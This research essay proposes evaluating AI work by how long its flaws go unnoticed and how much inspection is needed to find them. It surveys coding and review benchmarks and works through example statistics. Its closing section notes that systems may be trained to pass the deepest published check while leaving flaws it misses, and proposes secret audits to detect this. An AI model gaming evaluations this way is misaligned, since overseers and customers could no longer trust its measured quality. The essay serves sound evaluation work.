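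Audits take time, and the model keeps changing while the experts work. In *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, Raj (2026) proposes storing late verdicts and adding a correction to later training steps. This reduced the bias caused by the delay by a factor of up to 48 on a small artificial problem. The method addresses delays of several training steps, but a thorough audit could take much longer.

If auditors wrongly fault 5% of the correct work they examine, correct work loses an average of only 0.04 points per output. But experts agreed only slightly more often than chance on the research proposals in the *TASTE* study, and on work like that, the penalty would fall almost equally on good and bad work.

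Auditors who examine the trained model to the same depth as before would also overestimate the improvement. In the valuation example, they would see the share of flawed work fall from 79% to 13%, while the true share fell only from 95% to 80%. A developer who trains on audits therefore needs a different and deeper audit to measure the result.

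## How an evaluation could report detection time and inspection depth

No published benchmark seems to score AI systems on how long flaws in their work stay unnoticed, or on how many flaws people find as they check more deeply. A few come close to measuring one of the two.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built the Foresight-SWE benchmark in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* from 212 pairs of pull requests. In each pair, the first pull request introduced a defect and the second repaired it. The median time between the two was 88 days and the mean was 158 days. They call this interval the defect's surface time, although it includes any time between discovery and repair. In one case, a change to the testing tool pytest caused trouble for some users, who had reported it by day 23, and developers fixed it on day 25.

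No system's score includes surface time. An agent receives only the first task, and it succeeds if it completes the task and avoids the known defect. The best of eleven models did so 24.5% of the time. The 88 days therefore refer to the original developers' defects, and nobody has measured how long the agents' own defects would last.

Lijo measured a detection curve for an AI reviewer, not for the system that wrote the work. The reviewer checked briefs containing a planted wrong figure and could look up a fixed number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught 0% of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

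Other studies use fixed intervals. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts changes that developers reversed within 30 days of merging them. Xia and Miller mark 10, 30, 90 and 180 days on their curves of bug fixes, and argue that measures of how code fares after the merge should become a standard addition to benchmarks. Both studies still date flaws by when they were repaired.

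### Benchmarks that make agents live with their mistakes

Some benchmarks give an agent a series of tasks in one project, so it must build on its own earlier work. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), overall scores fell from more than 80% on isolated tasks to 38% on continuous ones.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, gave agents 100 tasks from 68 projects. In each task, the agents had to develop a project's code towards a later version, which the original developers had reached after 233 days on average. The agents worked in up to 20 rounds. If a_i is the agent's progress on the project's tests after round i, the final score after N rounds is

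e = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

When γ is 1, every round counts equally, and a larger γ gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The first agent scores higher overall when γ is 1, 0.50 to 0.47, but the second scores higher when γ is 2, 0.53 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of γ also changed the ranking of real models. Most of the 20 models they tested, all from early 2026 or earlier, broke at least one working feature in more than three-quarters of the tasks.

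A low score on a later task may only mean that the task was hard. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier changes. The share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the code also had to pass the tests for all earlier tasks.

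Two-thirds of the agents' own starting versions already failed an earlier test. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved. So the disadvantage came mostly from errors the agents had left behind, and little of it came from code that was hard to work with.

In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

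Benchmarks like these could report detection time with little extra work by counting the tasks that follow an error until the agent notices it. Evaluators would record the stage at which an agent introduced each error and the stage at which the agent first noticed it. If agents noticed 5.1% of the remaining errors at every stage, 59% would still be unnoticed after ten stages. In practice, the rate would probably fall as agents found the obvious errors.

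### A proposed design

The design proposed below combines parts of these studies. It measures inspection depth with timed checks and detection time with work that people actually use.

1. Choose tasks at random from those that customers or employers really commissioned, in one field at a time.
2. Give each task to every AI system under test, and to people working without AI, with the same sources.
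3. Remove names, signatures and file histories, so that reviewers don't know who or what did the work.
4. Have three reviewers check each output separately, one for 5 minutes, one for an hour and one for eight hours. Decide at random which reviewer gets which output and how long they have.
5. Plant known flaws in extra copies of some outputs, to measure how many flaws the reviewers miss.
6. Have experts audit a random subset with every source and tool they want and no fixed time limit.
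7. Deliver a separate random set of outputs to the people who asked for them, and follow that set for a year.
8. Settle disagreements about what counts as a flaw with a rule written before anyone starts checking.

Separate five-minute and one-hour checks show what a quick reader would catch, and they add only 65 minutes per output to the eight-hour check. Recording when the reviewer finds each flaw during a single eight-hour check would be simpler, but a reviewer with eight hours may spend the first five minutes getting an overview, while one with only five minutes goes straight to the conclusions. Evaluators who can run only one check per output can randomly assign each output to one of the three time limits, but then each point on the curve is based on only a third of the outputs.

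Evaluators should hide who wrote each output from reviewers but leave the output unedited. Tangled code or confident prose may be why a flaw goes unnoticed, so tidying it up could change the result. Afterwards, evaluators can ask reviewers to guess who wrote each output. If the guesses are usually right, the evaluation wasn't really blind.

An evaluation can plant flaws to measure how well its reviewers catch them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, so the detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant.

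Planted flaws also tend to be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve AI models review code for computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), AI reviewers' F1 scores fell by 92% when the researchers counted only real bugs. Evaluators can narrow this gap by planting errors that AI systems made in earlier work, and they should report results for planted and real flaws separately.

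Someone must also confirm that the natural flaws reviewers report are real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both planted and natural mistakes to test an AI program that looks for mistakes in research papers. The program caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 real papers. If the program caught the same share of natural mistakes as planted ones, as the Mills model assumes, those papers would contain about 440 mistakes. The total would be higher if natural mistakes are harder to find.

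### Who decides what counts as a flaw

The rule for settling disputes can matter more than the choice of reviewers. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined medical notes written by three AI products that listen to consultations. One AI model reviewed the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions, confirming 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones.

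A physician on the team then checked a sample without knowing the verdicts. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 errors that the strict review had accepted, but also judged all nine it had rejected to be real. The strict rule therefore produced a reliable list but left out real errors. Neither rule is simply correct, so readers can learn little from a flaw rate unless they know which rule was used.

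A good rule would include examples from the field and cover cases where the task didn't specify something. Two experts could apply it without knowing which system produced the output or how long the reviewer had, and a third could decide if they disagree. Cases the third expert can't settle should be counted separately.

### Following work that people use

Evaluators can't knowingly leave a serious flaw in work that someone relies on, so the year-long study should use outputs that none of its reviewers have checked. Customers review these outputs as they normally would, and evaluators record when anyone first reports a flaw. At the end of the year, experts audit the original versions and add the flaws that nobody noticed. Planted flaws must never reach a customer. In a field such as medicine, delivering outputs that the study hasn't checked may be too risky, so evaluators may have to audit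 everything before delivery and report only the timed checks.

Many customers correct an error without telling anyone, so evaluators should also ask them at fixed dates whether they have found anything wrong. The question may prompt customers to look for errors. Asking a random half of them only at the end would show how much difference that makes.

Wu (2026) gives an example of such records in *When Errors Become Narratives*, which describes 22 incidents that automatic checks missed in Wu's personal assistant, a system of about 40 scheduled AI jobs. The incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people reading the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of the failures. The longest was a backup failure. The tools used to investigate it lacked permission to read the disk and returned nothing, which was recorded as normal.

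Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Public registries, such as Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material, could add the same two fields.

### Two systems whose ranking reverses

Suppose an evaluation collects 200 business reports from each of two systems, A and B. For simplicity, each report has at most one flaw, and longer checks find everything that shorter ones find.

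| Time per report | A: flawed reports found | B: flawed reports found | B minus A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24 (12%) | 8 (4%) | −8 points | 2.7 |
| 1 hour | 30 (15%) | 24 (12%) | −3 points | 3.4 |
| 8 hours | 32 (16%) | 44 (22%) | +6 points | 3.9 |

A benchmark with a five-minute check would rank B well ahead, but one with an eight-hour check would rank A ahead. Even the eight-hour figures are minimums. If reviewers caught 80% of planted flaws in eight hours, and natural flaws were as easy to find, the true shares would be 20% for A and 27.5% for B.

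The final 6-point gap could be due to chance. Its standard error is

√[(0.16 × 0.84 + 0.22 × 0.78)/200] = 0.039,

or 3.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14 points. To have an 80% chance of showing that a real gap of this size isn't due to chance, the evaluation would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.22 × 0.78)/0.06²,

which is about 670 reports per system. If both systems do the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, fewer may be enough. For instance, if both reports were flawed on 8% of tasks, fewer than 500 tasks would do.

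Eight of A's reports (4%) and 36 of B's (18%) have a flaw that the eight-hour check finds and the five-minute check misses. The gap is 14 points, with a standard error of 3.0, and about 80 reports per system would probably have been enough to detect it. An evaluator can therefore be confident that B's flaws get past quick readers more often than A's, even without knowing which system makes more mistakes.

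The written rule could still change the order of A and B. If it excluded 14 of B's 44 flaws as matters of taste and none of A's, 15% of B's reports would have flaws, compared with 16% of A's.

### What to report

Suppose a year of follow-up shows that flaws a five-minute check can find surface after 2 days of use, those that take an hour of checking surface after 20 days, and those that take eight hours surface after 200 days. The results for the two systems would then be:

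| Per 100 reports | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports found in eight hours | 16 | 22 |
| Flaws left after a 5-minute check | 4 | 18 |
| Flaws left after a 1-hour check | 1 | 10 |
| Flaws still unnoticed after 30 days of use | 1 | 10 |
| Total days that flaws go unnoticed | 284 | 2,168 |

The last row matters most to a customer whose losses grow daily. If each flaw costs $10 a day until somebody notices it, A's flaws cost about $28 per report and B's about $217. B has 1.4 times as many flawed reports but does 7.6 times as much harm. In general, the average harm per output is

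H = (1/N) · Σ cᵢ · min(tᵢ, τ),

where N is the number of outputs, cᵢ the daily cost of flaw i, tᵢ the number of days it goes unnoticed and τ the length of the follow-up. The sum includes flaws that users never noticed and the final audit found. Some flaws do all their damage in one day, when a manager signs a contract, and for those evaluators should use the actual loss.

The average detection time is 18 days for A's flaws and 99 days for B's. This average can be misleading on its own because it can rise when a system improves and fall when it gets worse. If A's developers removed 20 of the 24 flaws that a five-minute check finds, A's average would rise to 44 days. If B's developers added obvious flaws to 44 sound reports, B's average would fall to about 50 days. An evaluation should therefore always report the number of flaws per 100 outputs with any average, and the share of flaws still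 undetected at each date.

Customers often don't know how much they will lose from a missed flaw. Lijo suggests reporting the loss at which their decision would change. Suppose each of B's reports saves 20 minutes of work compared with A's, and the customer checks every report for five minutes. With B, 14 more flawed reports per 100 get past the check, so B is worth using only if a missed flaw takes less than 20/0.14, or about 143, minutes of work to deal with later.

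A company may also want to claim that a system's work needs no checking. Lijo points out that supporting this claim with 95% confidence takes about 3/q consecutive audits without a flaw, where q is the acceptable flaw rate. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 audits, and they must be deep enough to find the flaws that matter.

Readers also need to know who the reviewers were, what tools and sources they had, how many planted flaws they caught and how many false alarms they raised. Rahman and colleagues recommend stating the smallest difference a study could reliably detect, so that readers don't mistake an inconclusive result for proof that two groups are equal.

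Repeated checks of the same output shouldn't count as independent evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of having AI review code. One found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and the other in 14 of 24. The difference was significant (p = 0.017) when all the attempts were treated as independent, but they were three repeats on each of eight cases. After Kwon allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.0625.

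### Objections

Developers replace AI models so often that a year of follow-up may end after most customers have switched to a newer one. Rahman and colleagues had this problem with Devin, which opened pull requests in only 6 of the 215 projects they had studied in the first half of 2026. The timed checks take only weeks, and evaluators can use results for older models to see how well those checks predict what happens in use. If flaws that needed eight hours of checking last year mostly took months to surface, a similar curve for a new model is an early warning. The prediction could fail if the new model makes different kinds of mistakes. Customers often keep using reports and code after they stop using the model that wrote them, so they can still learn from late results about work they depend on.

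Expert time is a more serious obstacle. Eight-hour checks of 400 reports take 3,200 hours, and settling the 6-point gap with 670 reports per system would take more than 10,000. Evaluators can reduce the hours by comparing only how many flaws get past a five-minute check, which needed about 80 reports per system, or 1,280 hours in total. They can also run the short checks on every output and the long one on only a random subset.

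The time saved by shortening each long check would not be worth the flaws experts would miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners who were given less time per application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

Purely human work is also hard to find. Rahman and colleagues estimate that AI had written the code or description in about 5.5% of the pull requests they had classed as human, though the data didn't record this. Such mislabeling makes the human and AI groups look more alike than they are. A true gap of 6 points would shrink to 5.7 if 5.5% of the human group were AI work, and to 3 if half of it were.

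An evaluation can avoid much of this by comparing ways of working instead of authors. It could assign each task at random to an AI system alone, a person using AI, or a person who agrees to work without AI on a monitored computer. For many employers, the realistic alternative to AI alone is now a person using AI, so that comparison may matter more to them than one with unaided people.

AI reviewers would make deep checks cheaper, but they may miss the same flaws as the AI that produced the work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discusses this risk for reviewers from the same company and cites work on models that repeat the same wrong answer. It also cites an earlier study in which AI critics found more bugs than unaided people but reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

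Reviewers from different companies may also miss the same flaws, as in Litvak's test. AI reviewers could do most of the checking if human experts audit a random subset without seeing the AI's findings. For each system under test, evaluators could report the share of flaws found by the experts that the AI reviewers missed. If AI reviewers miss 10% of system A's flaws and 40% of system B's, any ranking based on their findings alone favors B.

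Finally, developers may train their systems against the deepest check in the evaluation, which could leave mainly flaws that this check misses. Evaluators can make this harder by using new tasks in every round, keeping some audits secret, and changing the auditors and their methods. Developers should state which checks they used in training. The year-long follow-up is harder to train against because its results arrive so late, but a developer could still use them for a later model. If a system's results on the published checks improve from one round to the next while customers and secret audits find as many flaws as before, its developers have probably trained it to pass the checks.
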